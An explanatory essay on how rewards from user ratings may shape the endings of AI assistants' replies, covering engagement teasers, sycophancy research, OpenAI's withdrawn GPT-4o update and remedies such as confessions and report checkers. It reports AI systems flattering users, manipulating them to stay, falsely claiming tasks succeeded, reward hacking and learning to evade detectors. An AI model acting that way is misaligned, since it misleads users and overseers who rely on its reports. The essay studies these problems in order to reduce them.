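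Curiosity hooks may therefore be more tempting, since they keep people talking and cause less resentment. ChatGPT's teasers resembled these hooks more than begging. They also appeared after ordinary answers, when the user had given no sign of wanting to leave. De Freitas and colleagues deliberately left general assistants out of their study, so neither the 37% figure nor the effects on users' opinions can be applied to ChatGPT.

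In October 2025, OpenAI added a section on respecting real-world ties to its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. The section discourages language that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. It would plainly cover a plea like "I exist solely for you. Please don't leave", an example from De Freitas and colleagues, but would not cover an offer to list famous heart patients.

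### What Anthropic tells Claude about leaving

After Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic added a rule about ending conversations to Claude's system prompt, the set of instructions that a company places before the user's first message in every conversation. When users indicate that they are ready to stop, Claude should respect this and neither ask them to stay nor try to draw out another message. This rule comes close to banning what the companion apps did.

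The rule depends on a signal from the user, so it doesn't apply to a teaser at the end of an ordinary reply. An instruction in *claude-opus-4.8 and claude-fable-5 claude.ai system prompt diff*, an unofficial copy of the prompts for two later models, covers some of those teasers. Under it, Claude should not end a response by offering to look up something the user has already asked for. It should search straight away, and offer to continue only if the further work is new. By that standard, GPT-5.2 Instant's closing offer about competitive balance would fail and GPT-5.3 Instant's offer about the quiet off-season would probably pass, even though it sounds more like a teaser.

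The public can't see all of Claude's instructions. For current models, Anthropic's *System prompts* publishes one version of the core prompt, which applies in some chats with web search turned off. In September 2026 the programmer Simon Willison asked Claude about an instruction that he couldn't find there. According to Claude's reply, several further blocks follow the core prompt, including rules for ending a conversation. A model's description of its own prompt can be wrong, but Willison concluded that Anthropic had left crucial portions out of the published prompt.

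Those rules concern a feature that lets Claude close a chat, which Anthropic reserves for extreme cases. In the company's demonstration, a user asks Claude to end the chat, and Claude first checks that the user understands nobody can send more messages in it. A notice with a feedback button then appears. This is one of the few situations in which a message is certain, when it is written, to be the assistant's last, and the request for a rating comes directly after it.

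### A pleasant rating and a longer chat

A company that rewards good ratings would want different endings from one that rewards time spent. A user who got what she came for is likely to rate a warm, complete goodbye well, but it gives her no reason to write again. An unfinished ending gives her one but may annoy her.

The table sets out four signals a company could reward and the closing each would favour.

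| Signal | Closing it would favour | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Heart on a message | A goodbye | Good: Han and colleagues trained on hearts, and "bye" became up to four times as common |
| Rating after a session | A warm, complete ending | Weak: Tartan's users gave higher ratings after a friendly goodbye, but nobody assigned the endings at random |
| Next message sent | A question, an offer or a hook | Partial: hooks kept people chatting in the experiments by De Freitas and colleagues, but nobody trained a model on the result |
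| Return the next day | Unclear: a satisfying ending, or an unfinished one that gives a reason to come back | None from training; manipulative farewells made people more inclined to quit |

Pang and colleagues' results with BlenderBot add little evidence about the third signal, because their control condition also made the chatbot ask for information more often.

Companies usually combine several signals, and a combination can favour a closing that neither signal would pick alone. In an invented example, a user has just finished preparing for a job interview, and the assistant can end in one of three ways:

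| Closing | Average rating out of 5 | Chance of another message |
|---|---|---|
| "Good luck tomorrow!" | 4.5 | 10% |
| "If you want, I can also suggest questions to ask them." | 4.4 | 25% |
| "Before you go, there's one question that trips up almost everyone…" | 4.1 | 40% |

If the reward is the rating plus a weight $\lambda$ times the chance of another message, the plain goodbye scores best when $\lambda$ is below about 0.67, and the hook scores best when $\lambda$ is above 2. Between those values the skippable offer scores best, because it gains much of the extra engagement and lowers the rating only slightly. A company that cared about both could end up with an assistant that says "If you want…" after every reply, without anyone choosing that style. This would fit what ChatGPT did in early 2026, but OpenAI hasn't explained where its teasers came from, and there are more ordinary explanations.

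OpenAI's decision to reduce teasers suggests that it cares about more than the number of messages. It may have acted on complaints, or on evidence that teasers were driving people away, in which case it was still protecting engagement, but over a longer period. After withdrawing the flattering GPT-4o update in 2025, OpenAI promised in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* to weight long-term user satisfaction heavily in its feedback.

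One possible measure is whether someone returns the next day, which would catch some of the harm that counting messages would reward. But people also return to things they feel unable to leave, so a companion app that made its users lonelier could still have a very high return rate.

### Where a closing comes from

A model may use a particular closing for any of three reasons. It may have learned the closing by imitation, because many of the example replies it trained on ended with an offer. The system prompt may contain an instruction to use it. Or reward training may have made it more common because replies that contained it scored well. It isn't possible to tell which of these is the cause from the replies alone.

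Instructions are the easiest to identify. OpenAI labels its January 2026 change to GPT-5.2 Instant's personality a system prompt update, so a company can make its assistant chattier without further training. The March entry on teasers has no such label, so that change could have come from a new prompt, new training or both.

The TechRadar writer's fix shows that an instruction can stop a closing question, but not how the habit began. OpenAI's own prompt might have included an instruction to ask those questions. Claude's rule about leaving is slightly more informative. Companies seldom forbid something a model never does, so Anthropic had probably seen Claude try to prolong conversations, or feared that it would.

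Outsiders could test this, because Anthropic's system prompt doesn't apply when developers use Claude through the API. A researcher could take 200 conversations that end with a message like "thanks, I'm off", send them to the same model with and without the rule, and count the replies that try to keep the user talking. The difference between the two counts would measure the rule's effect. Any attempts made without the rule would be the result of training, though the test couldn't show whether the model learned them through imitation or reward.

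Tracing a behavior to the reward requires comparing two versions of one model that differ only in the reward. Meta's experiment with hearts made this comparison, so the extra goodbyes must have come from the reward or from how the model was trained to maximize it. None of the cases here includes a comparable experiment for ChatGPT's offers.

The companion apps are the most difficult case. A character might plead with the user because its training data includes a lot of fiction about pleading lovers, because the app's instructions describe it as clingy, or because the company rewarded longer chats. De Freitas and colleagues recorded only the apps' replies. The companies' financial interest makes the last explanation plausible, but a company could also profit from a habit it never trained for and see no reason to remove it.

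A company with access to its own models could settle the matter fairly easily. It could count closing offers after the model has learned from example replies and again after reward training. If offers appeared in 60% of replies both times, imitation would be enough to explain them. If they rose from 20% to 60%, reward training would be responsible, though the reward might have favoured something else that tended to occur in the same replies, such as length. To check, the company could delete the offer from a few thousand replies, change nothing else, and see whether their scores fall.

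## How rewards for endings differ from sycophancy

Most research on how seeking approval distorts an assistant's replies concerns agreement and flattery, which researchers call sycophancy. ChatGPT's "If you want…" did neither. If a reward for good endings were just another form of sycophancy, existing tests would already detect it and existing remedies might already reduce it.

### What researchers count as sycophancy

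Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, define sycophancy broadly, as seeking human approval in unwanted ways. Their tests are narrower, because each starts from something the user says. In one, the user suggests a wrong answer but admits to being unsure, which lowered accuracy by up to 27% among the five assistants tested. In another, the user asks for feedback on a poem, an argument or a maths solution and says "I really like" it or "I really dislike" it. The assistants' feedback was more positive when the user liked the text and more negative when the user disliked it, even though the text was the same.

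Requests for personal advice often contain no claim anyone could check. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines sycophancy as excessive protection of the user's "face", a term from sociology for the self-image a person wants to maintain in front of others. The researchers compared eight models' answers to personal questions with people's answers. The models offered emotional validation in 76% of cases, and the people did so in 22%. In cases from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the user to be in the wrong, the models sided with the user 42% of the time.

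Some of the same researchers then tested how people respond to this. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that 11 models affirmed users' actions about 50% more often than people did (49% in the version published in *Science*; Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026). In one experiment, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an assistant for eight rounds. Those whose assistant took their side rated its responses about 9% higher in quality than those whose assistant didn't.

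Participants gave that rating after the conversation, so the experiment is good evidence that retrospective ratings reward sycophancy. But the assistant was sycophantic throughout, so the experiment can't show whether the last rounds mattered most. A variant in which the assistant sided with the user only in the first four rounds, or only in the last four, would test that.

### Sycophancy in current models

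The newest measurements come from *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which a language model plays a user who sends five messages and often pushes for a particular answer. A second model judges the assistant's five replies. Of the eight assistants tested, Grok 4.6 was sycophantic in the fewest conversations (26.2%), followed by GPT-6 Astra (27.4%), and Gemini 3.8 Flash was sycophantic in the most (64.4%). The team wrote the scenarios to provoke sycophancy and preferred those in which a trial model failed, so these percentages don't estimate how often ordinary users encounter it.

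In 94% of the failures, the passage the judge cited came after the assistant's first reply. If failures were equally likely in all five replies, the figure would be 80%. Part of the excess follows from the scoring rules, since the most common failure was giving up a sound position under pressure, and an assistant can't give up a position before it has stated one. The user also keeps pushing, so later replies face more pressure. Neither explanation involves a reward for ending well. In real use, though, later replies are closer to when the user rates the conversation, so researchers who looked only at when failures occur could easily mistake accumulated pressure for an effect of endings.

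In a Meta study, *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) count only inappropriate agreement as sycophancy, because agreeing with a user who is right is not a fault. They gave 14 models single messages designed to invite such agreement, and the models agreed inappropriately at rates from 0.18% to 47.88%. Adding a short profile of the user directly before the message raised every model's rate, by 6.97 percentage points on average.

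It is less clear how much of this comes from human ratings. Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 pairs of replies from a public Anthropic dataset, using 23 features to predict which reply a crowdworker had chosen. Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors, though no single feature changed the probability of a reply being chosen by more than about 6%. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found, in the same dataset, that crowdworkers chose the more agreeable reply in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%.

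However, the gap was often largest where the user was right. It fell to 3.4 points when users made unjustified claims about moral or personal matters. It was 23.4 points among Chatbot Arena's public voters and −2.3 points in a dataset designed to capture the values of annotators in five countries. Of the three datasets, Chatbot Arena is the most similar to a thumbs button, so user ratings may encourage sycophancy more than paid annotation does.

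Training on such preferences doesn't always make a model more sycophantic. When Sharma and colleagues used the reward model for Anthropic's Claude 2 to select replies, the replies became less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer. Some kinds of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but they were already present beforehand.

### Four cases

Sycophancy depends on what the user believes or wants to hear about herself, while a reward for endings depends on where in the exchange the assistant says something. Suppose a user planning to open a café asks an assistant to review her plan.

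Suppose a user believes she can play recorded music without a licence. The assistant tells her she needs one, explains how to apply, and ends, "Good luck with the opening!" The reply isn't sycophantic, because it corrects her. The last line might still raise her rating, even if she had no opinion about licences. Pulipaka and colleagues score warmth separately from giving in to the user, so they would have no reason to mark this reply down. They criticise the face-based benchmark for counting acknowledgement of a user's feelings as sycophancy, which can penalise appropriate warmth.

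She also thinks that half her expected sales is a reasonable rent. The assistant agrees in the middle of its reply, and its ending, which only gives the deadline for signing the lease, does nothing to win her approval. The agreement is still sycophantic if the assistant would have called the rent too high without knowing her opinion.

Later she asks a coding agent to repair the café's booking page. The agent runs no tests and reports, "All tests pass." None of Sharma and colleagues' sycophancy tests would detect this, because she has no opinion about the code for the agent to match. In a loose sense the agent has told her what she wants to hear, but almost every user hopes the page works, so the agent doesn't need to know anything about her. The claim earns approval because she can't see that the agent skipped the tests. It would mislead her just as much in the first line of the report as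 in the last, so this isn't a clear case of end-weighting either.

Finally, the assistant ends its review of her plan with, "This is one of the best café plans I've ever seen." If the plan is ordinary, the line is sycophantic wherever it appears. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) reports that most excessive praise is of this kind, exaggerating the quality of what the user has produced. If ratings also give more weight to endings, the same praise raises the rating more in the last line than in the middle. The reward for sycophancy and the reward for endings then both favour this line, and nobody could tell from the reply alone which had produced it.

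### One problem or two

Sharma and colleagues' broad definition could cover all four cases, since each might involve an unwanted bid for approval. There is a good argument for using it that way, because flattery and misleading endings can both earn high ratings when ratings depend on something other than the quality of the work. A company that based its rewards on quality alone would remove both incentives. A model may also learn the two behaviors together. Williams and colleagues trained a model to advise people about risky choices, and it then claimed that failed bookings had succeeded, even though it had no training on bookings. It may have learned a general habit of saying whatever people rate highly.

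One reason to treat rewards for endings separately from sycophancy is that the two behaviors have different triggers. If users stopped revealing their opinions, an assistant would have much less to agree with, but it could still end every reply with a teaser or a confident summary. The two may also affect raters differently. Flattering the user may do little to sway an annotator who is judging someone else's conversation, because her own self-image isn't at stake, but a confident last line could impress her as much as it impresses the user.

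Tests for sycophancy can also miss a misleading ending or count it as an improvement. Cheng and colleagues treat hedging and indirect language as sycophantic because an assistant may use them to avoid telling someone what to do. By that measure, a model that replaced its careful closings with "In short, it works" would look less sycophantic. Pulipaka and colleagues score the worst turn wherever it falls, so moving a flattering sentence to the end wouldn't affect the score. Their benchmark also leaves out agents that use tools, so it doesn't cover false reports about tests.

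A remedy for sycophancy may do little to change the endings that ratings reward. When Pulipaka and colleagues instructed the eight assistants to put accuracy first, sycophancy fell in all of them, and GPT-6 Astra's rate dropped from 27.4% to 3.1%. The instruction might also discourage false summaries, but it would not rule out accurate offers to say more. With the same instruction, Gemini 3.8 Flash failed to respond properly to users' feelings in 41.8% of the relevant scenarios, up from 5.5%. An assistant that becomes this cold may also drop its warm sign-offs, including those that follow good work.

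Even sycophancy may be too broad a category. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) argues that agreement and praise are separate behaviours. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) points out that two models with the same overall score may fail for different reasons and need different remedies. Adding endings to that score would make it even harder to interpret. It seems better to measure endings and sycophancy separately, even if the same ratings turn out to encourage both.

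### Two experiments that would separate them

In the first experiment, researchers could make two versions of a few thousand reviews of users' plans, inserting "This is a strong plan" halfway through one version and at the end of the other. A reward model would score both. Because the user's message and the rest of the review would be identical, any difference in score would have to come from the sentence's position.

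Moving the praise to the end also means the original last sentence no longer comes last, which could itself change the score. The researchers should therefore repeat the test with a neutral sentence of similar length, such as "The plan has three parts." If moving either sentence raised the score by the same amount, the gain would come from replacing the original ending. If only moving the praise raised the score, the reward model would be scoring praise higher because it came last.

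The second experiment would keep the replies and their endings fixed and change only the opinion in the user's message, from "I really like this plan" to "I really dislike this plan." Sharma and colleagues also varied whether the user liked a text, but they measured how the assistants replied.

Comparing the two scores directly would be misleading. A reward model trained on pairs learns only the differences between replies to the same message, so its scores can be higher for one message than for another whatever the reply. The researchers would need to score two endings for each message, "Overall, this is a strong plan" and "Overall, this is a weak plan", and compare how much higher the first scores than the second. Suppose the positive ending scores 0.5 points higher than the negative one when the user likes the plan and 0.3 points lower when she dislikes it. The difference of 0.8 points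 measures how much the reward depends on her opinion. If the positive ending scored 0.5 points higher in both cases, the reward model would favor positive endings but wouldn't be sycophantic.

The user's opinion should also be equally close to the reply in every version. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' study, a user profile added 6.97 points to inappropriate agreement when it came directly before the question, but only 3.87 when a long, unrelated technical conversation separated them. Sycophancy can therefore also depend on where the assistant reads about the user, whereas a reward for endings concerns the position of what the assistant writes.

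Researchers could combine both experiments with human raters. Because they can't assign people opinions, they could ask everyone to write a short plan, then randomly show each person feedback on her own plan or someone else's. The feedback would praise the plan halfway through, at the end, or not at all. The table gives invented figures for how much the praise raises the average rating out of 5, compared with the same feedback without it.

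| | Praise in the middle | Praise at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Someone else's plan | +0.1 | +0.3 |
| The rater's own plan | +0.5 | +1.0 |

Moving praise of someone else's plan from the middle to the end adds 0.2, which is the effect of position without flattery. In the middle, praising the rater's own plan adds 0.4 more than praising someone else's, which is the effect of flattery without the ending. Together these effects would bring praise of the rater's own plan at the end to 0.7, so the remaining 0.3 means that flattery raises ratings more when it comes last. If ratings have a standard deviation of 1, about 350 people in each of the four groups with praise would give an 80% chance of detecting that extra 0.3 at the 5% significance level. This requires about 1,400 people, plus the two groups without praise. Cheng, Lee and colleagues' 2025 experiments had 1,604 participants, so a study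 of this size is realistic.

### The GPT-4o update

The best-known case of ratings apparently making an assistant worse is OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025. OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, it had concluded that the model's behaviour was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

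OpenAI reported that the updated model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI thinks the newly added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings probably made the problem worse, because user feedback can favour agreeable replies. It had expected the ratings to be useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

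Besides the ratings, the update changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI's account doesn't include a comparison in which only the ratings changed. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later found that a profile of the user increased inappropriate agreement in all 14 models, including by 21.4 points in the smaller GPT-4o mini, which makes memory a more plausible contributor. But their profiles were synthetic, and they didn't test the withdrawn update.

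Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations looked fine, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. But they didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and OpenAI's release process had no specific test for it. OpenAI released the update because of the favourable user results, a decision it later called wrong. A model that had learned to make poor work look good with a pleasing ending could pass the same tests, because users would presumably like the ending too.

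Neither of OpenAI's two accounts mentions endings. The faults it lists are responses to what users believed, felt or wanted to do, so they count as sycophancy. The testers' concern about tone and style might have included how replies ended, but OpenAI gives no examples. OpenAI said in its first statement that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Someone who rates a reply immediately might be responding to a cheerful last line, but might just as easily be responding to agreement in the first. The update is therefore reasonable evidence that user ratings can increase sycophancy, but it isn't evidence about endings in particular. Meta's experiment with hearts is much more informative about endings, because Han and colleagues compared versions with different weights on hearts and counted the goodbyes.

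If OpenAI still has both versions of GPT-4o, it could test whether endings contributed to the withdrawn version's advantage with users. It could give both versions the same prompts and ask one group of people to compare the full replies, a second to compare them without their last paragraphs, and a third to compare them with a middle paragraph of similar length removed instead, since any cut might change which reply people prefer. If the withdrawn version lost its advantage only when the last paragraphs were missing, the advantage came from its endings. If it kept its advantage in all three comparisons, users must have liked something earlier in the replies.

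## Ways to stop training from rewarding a misleading ending

OpenAI withdrew the flattering GPT-4o update. A company that wants to keep learning from user ratings needs a less drastic remedy, and the simplest is to give those ratings less weight in the reward.

### Counting a heart only when the answer is good

Han and colleagues at Meta tried several weights for the heart score and found that adjusting the weight was an effective way to limit over-optimisation. But goodbyes nearly tripled even at the lowest non-zero weight they tried, so lowering the weight reduces the problem without removing it. They also proposed counting the heart score only when a reply's helpfulness score is high, but didn't test this.

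Suppose a traveller asks whether her ticket is valid on a later train. In reply A, the assistant correctly tells her that it isn't and explains how to change it. In reply B, the assistant tells her that the ticket is valid and ends, "Have a wonderful trip!" A scores 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.2 for predicted hearts, while B scores 0.5 and 0.8. A weighted sum adds the heart score, multiplied by its weight, to the helpfulness score. Under the condition, hearts count only if helpfulness is at least 0.6.

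| Weight on hearts | Sum: A | Sum: B | Condition: A | Condition: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

B scores higher than A under the sum once the weight exceeds one third, but it can't do so at any weight under the condition, because its hearts never count.

A weight of 0.1 would be safe here, but no weight is safe for every pair. If B had scored 0.68 for helpfulness, the sum would rank B higher at any weight above about 0.03. The condition would also rank B higher, because 0.68 clears the bar. The condition therefore works only if wrong answers get low helpfulness scores. If annotators missed factual errors, as Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers did, the helpfulness model would learn to give wrong answers like B high scores, and B's hearts would count.

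A fixed bar would also be hard to set, because a reward model's scores aren't comparable between prompts. Meta could instead keep the two most helpful of its four replies to each prompt and choose between them by predicted hearts. It would then have to score the same replies for both helpfulness and predicted hearts, which it didn't do in the experiment.

The best measurement of such a condition comes from mathematics. In *H²R*, Tu, Li and Wen (2026) trained a small model with a reward that combined the correctness of a proof with a language model's score for the quality of its reasoning. When an incorrect proof received no reward, regardless of its reasoning score, the trained model solved 45.65% of the test problems. When the reward was a weighted sum of correctness and reasoning score, the model solved 39.13%, and 34.2% of its incorrect answers got a high reasoning score. The two success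 rates match 21 and 18 correct answers out of the 46 problems not used in training, a difference of about three problems.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of reinforcement learning, reports a similar success with an agent that had been raising its reward by getting worse at its task. The agent stopped doing this when rewards for good habits counted only if its answer was correct. However, if nearly every attempt fails, the agent almost never receives the extra reward and learns nothing from it.

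Other methods are less abrupt. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) multiplies the reward by a second model's confidence that the reply is genuinely good. In the simplest version, a reply that scores 2 with a confidence of 0.1 gets a reward of 0.2. This works only for positive scores, because multiplying −2 by 0.1 would raise it to −0.2. *IR³* (2026) proposes a ceiling on reward hacking, with a penalty that grows while the model exceeds the ceiling and shrinks afterwards. Meta could use such a ceiling to limit how often a model says goodbye to users who haven't said they are leaving.

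If reward is conditional on correctness and a failed task gets none whatever the agent reports, the agent no longer gains anything by falsely claiming success, but it doesn't gain anything by admitting failure either. Rewarding honesty about failures requires judging the report separately.

### Hiding the ending from the judge

A company could also remove the closing before anyone rates the work. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, tested this with language models as judges. The judges read records of simulated customer-service conversations in which a database showed whether the agent had done what the customer asked. In a false success, the agent's last message claimed it had succeeded when it hadn't.

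The table shows how often a judge would give a real success a better verdict than a false one if given one of each at random. Guessing would give 50%.

| Judge | Everything shown | Closing removed | Only user requests and tool records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.6% | 64.0% | 60.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 57.3% | 55.1% | 54.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53.0% | 53.4% | 47.9% |
| GPT-4o | 48.8% | 52.1% | 54.5% |
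| o3-mini | 47.8% | 55.4% | 55.0% |

Removing the closing helped four of the five judges, but none became reliable. With only about 100 conversations of each kind, differences of this size could be due to chance.

The judges would also prefer a false claim of success to an honest admission of failure in 70% to 82% of pairs, although the agent had failed in both cases. Advani attributes this to confident closing language, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the preference persisted when the judges saw no closing, and even when they saw none of the agent's messages. Agents that admit failure often hand the customer over to a person, and the judges may have noticed the handover in the tool records.

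In a smaller test, GPT-4o took records in which the assistant had failed and admitted it, and rewrote only the last messages to claim success. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, as judges, each changed its verdict in 11 of 45 cases. This is direct evidence that a false ending can get a better verdict for identical work, although most verdicts stayed the same and no humans rated the conversations.

Even if hiding closings works, raters can't reward an honest admission they never see, so training wouldn't encourage accurate closings. A company could instead replace each closing with a standard form, filled in automatically from the tool records, that lists the files changed and the tests run. Raters would then see the facts without the agent's enthusiastic wording, but someone would still have to judge the real closing separately.

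### Separating facts from tone

For chat replies, one group of raters could check the facts while a separate group rates the tone, much as in Hosking and colleagues' study. The company could then count tone only for replies that pass the factual check. Meta proposed the same kind of condition, but with a weaker test of quality.

It is cheaper to collect ordinary votes and adjust for tone afterwards. Arena's *Sentiment Control* describes this method for the Chatbot Arena rankings. A language model classifies each reply on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive, and the ranking formula estimates and discounts the effects of sentiment and the number of emojis on votes. A company could also measure the sentiment of each reply's last paragraph separately.

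Arena acknowledged a weakness in an earlier version of this method, which adjusted for features such as length. Longer answers may also be better, so the adjustment can remove the effect of real quality along with that of style. The same could happen with cheerful closings if assistants write them mostly after good work. Randomly adding and removing the closing would avoid this problem.

Collecting ratings after the user has run the code or taken the trip would also help, because by then she could have discovered a false claim.

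### Checking a final report against the record

Lang and colleagues' theory implies that raters should see everything the agent did. But a tool record can run to hundreds of steps, and the judges in Advani's study made poor use of it. A checker has an easier task if it looks for the evidence for one claim at a time.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* tests FaithDetector, a checker of this kind. The researchers first examined 435 reports from SWE-chat by hand and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of them. That share is far higher than Transluce's 1.8% of sessions because it includes minor errors.

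FaithDetector uses GPT-6 Astra with instructions based on common kinds of misreporting. It identified 86.98% of the unfaithful claims, and 90.93% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When the researchers simply asked the same model to find unfaithful claims, the figures were 59.71% and 78.75%. The published rates imply that FaithDetector missed about 60 of roughly 480 unfaithful claims and wrongly flagged about 40 faithful ones. The researchers measured these rates against their own labels, and they acknowledge that the labels and the detector could share errors.

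The hardest claims to check are those that go slightly beyond the work the agent actually did. In one case, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done," but it had uploaded the result to the wrong copy of the project, so the user's request was unfinished. In another, an agent tested a plug-in with a stand-in for the real program and assured the user that it should start normally, but it hung. The researchers suggest that the agent should have said that the test succeeded with a stand-in and that it hadn't yet checked the real program.

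*AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, suggests checking claims of completion first. It compared the builders' final reports with records of their actions and found nine reports that contradicted the records, all of which claimed completion. It found no contradictions in the 21 reports that admitted failure or partial completion. In one of the nine, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final file worked on both test cases, but that file differed from every version it had run. A simple program could catch this by comparing the delivered file with the tested ones.

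A correct verdict doesn't guarantee an accurate report. In *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion*, Gao (2026) gave coding agents records of the checks that had run. All 122 verdicts they delivered were correct, but 16 responses misreported facts and another 11 went beyond what the agents had permission to do. A reward that depended only on the verdict would not have penalized these errors.

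### OpenAI's confessions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a confession after its answer, to try to get an honest account from the model itself. A system message asks for the confession, in which the model lists the instructions it should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties.

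A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and that score never affects the reward for the main answer. A model that cheats on a task and admits it therefore keeps any reward it got by cheating and also gets a reward for confessing.

*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why honesty might be the easier strategy in a confession. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50% chance of fooling the tests, so cheating earns more reward. Lying in the confession might also work half the time, but the model can usually point to the trick as proof that it cheated. If the judge accepts a true confession more than half the time, confessing earns more reward than lying.

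OpenAI tested this idea with a judge that was bad at counting. The tasks asked for sentences of particular lengths, and the model learned to write "(12)" after sentences that didn't have 12 words. The judge became worse at detecting failures in the answers. An equally weak judge graded the confessions, yet they became more accurate, and by the end the model admitted nearly all its failures.

On tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke its instructions without confessing in an average of 4.4% of cases. OpenAI's wording suggests this is a share of all answers. If so, the share of breaches left unconfessed depends on how often the model broke its instructions. It would be about 9% if the model did so in half its answers, and 44% if it did so in a tenth. OpenAI attributes most of the missed confessions to confusion, for example when the instructions were ambiguous or the model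 hadn't noticed its mistake.

In January 2026, Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after a newer training run. Training made the model much more likely to say clearly that it had broken an instruction when it had misbehaved, and changed little when it had behaved well. Confessions appeared to get worse on one test, which gave the model a reason to do badly on purpose. In most of the cases missed on that test, the model admitted giving wrong answers but not that it had done so to meet a condition for release.

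They also compared confessions with the model's written reasoning as evidence for a monitoring system. The reasoning was often more useful, though many of the tests involved detecting the influence of a hint rather than wrongdoing. A confession may also omit problems that nobody thought to ask about.

The main limitation for endings is that a confession doesn't change the incentive behind the answer. An agent could still tell the user "All tests pass" in its final report because users rate that well, then confess to the company that it ran none. The company could show users the confession. But if it then trained on their ratings of the answer and confession together, it would remove the separation that makes confessions work, and admissions could lower the reward again.

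OpenAI describes the work as a small-scale proof of concept. *Split Personality Training* (2026) adds that honesty training could in theory make the model worse at its ordinary tasks, because both use the same weights. The paper's method puts the honest persona in a small add-on that is switched off while the model does those tasks.

### Rules in the product, and their costs

A written rule, such as Anthropic's instruction not to keep departing users talking, can change an ending without any training. Coding agents are already instructed to report the commands they ran and the results, according to *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*. But a rule doesn't change the reward, so a model that learned teasers from its reward could start using them again wherever the rule is absent, or find a wording that the rule doesn't cover. Similarly, Williams and colleagues'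 booking assistant began talking users out of booking when a filter blocked its false confirmations.

Rules against confident or cheerful wording can also penalise good work. Advani trained a simple program to recognise false successes from the wording of conversations. Its strongest clues were "has been" and "successfully", but it did almost as well without its top 30. When it flagged the most suspicious 10% of conversations, it caught 72% of the false successes, but half of those it flagged were real successes. Penalising every flagged conversation could discourage assistants from plainly reporting success even when the work had succeeded. Chat assistants may become curt, as Gemini 3.8 Flash did when Pulipaka and colleagues told it to put accuracy first.

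Penalties for false claims have a related problem, because an agent can avoid them by claiming nothing. Suppose an agent finishes nine of ten changes, and a grader adds a point for each true statement and subtracts one for each false statement.

| Final report | Points if only false statements count | Points if true statements count too |
|---|---|---|
| "All ten changes are done." | −1 | 8 |
| "Nine changes are done. The date filter isn't." | 0 | 10 |
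| "I made some changes. Please check them." | 0 | 1 |

Under the first scheme, the vague report scores as well as the honest one. Giving credit for true statements fixes this, but the grader should count only statements about what the user asked for, or agents will pad their reports with trivial truths. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* proposes testing graders with an overstated, a faithful and an over-hedged report of the same work. All three should get the same score for the work, and the faithful one should get the highest score for reporting.

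A grader that passes this test can still be misled once a model is trained against it. Suppose the model gains 1 point when a false claim escapes FaithDetector and loses 1 when it is caught. At the published detection rate of 87%, the model loses an average of 0.74 points per false claim. If it learns a wording that escapes detection 80% of the time, it gains an average of 0.6 instead. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), training against three language-model judges raised the share of wrong answers they accepted from 41.2% to 73.3% without improving accuracy, though a judge that first committed to its own answer was much harder to fool.

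A company that rewards honest reports should have people check a random sample of reports that it never uses in training. If the detector passes more reports each month but people find just as many false claims, the model is learning to get past the detector.
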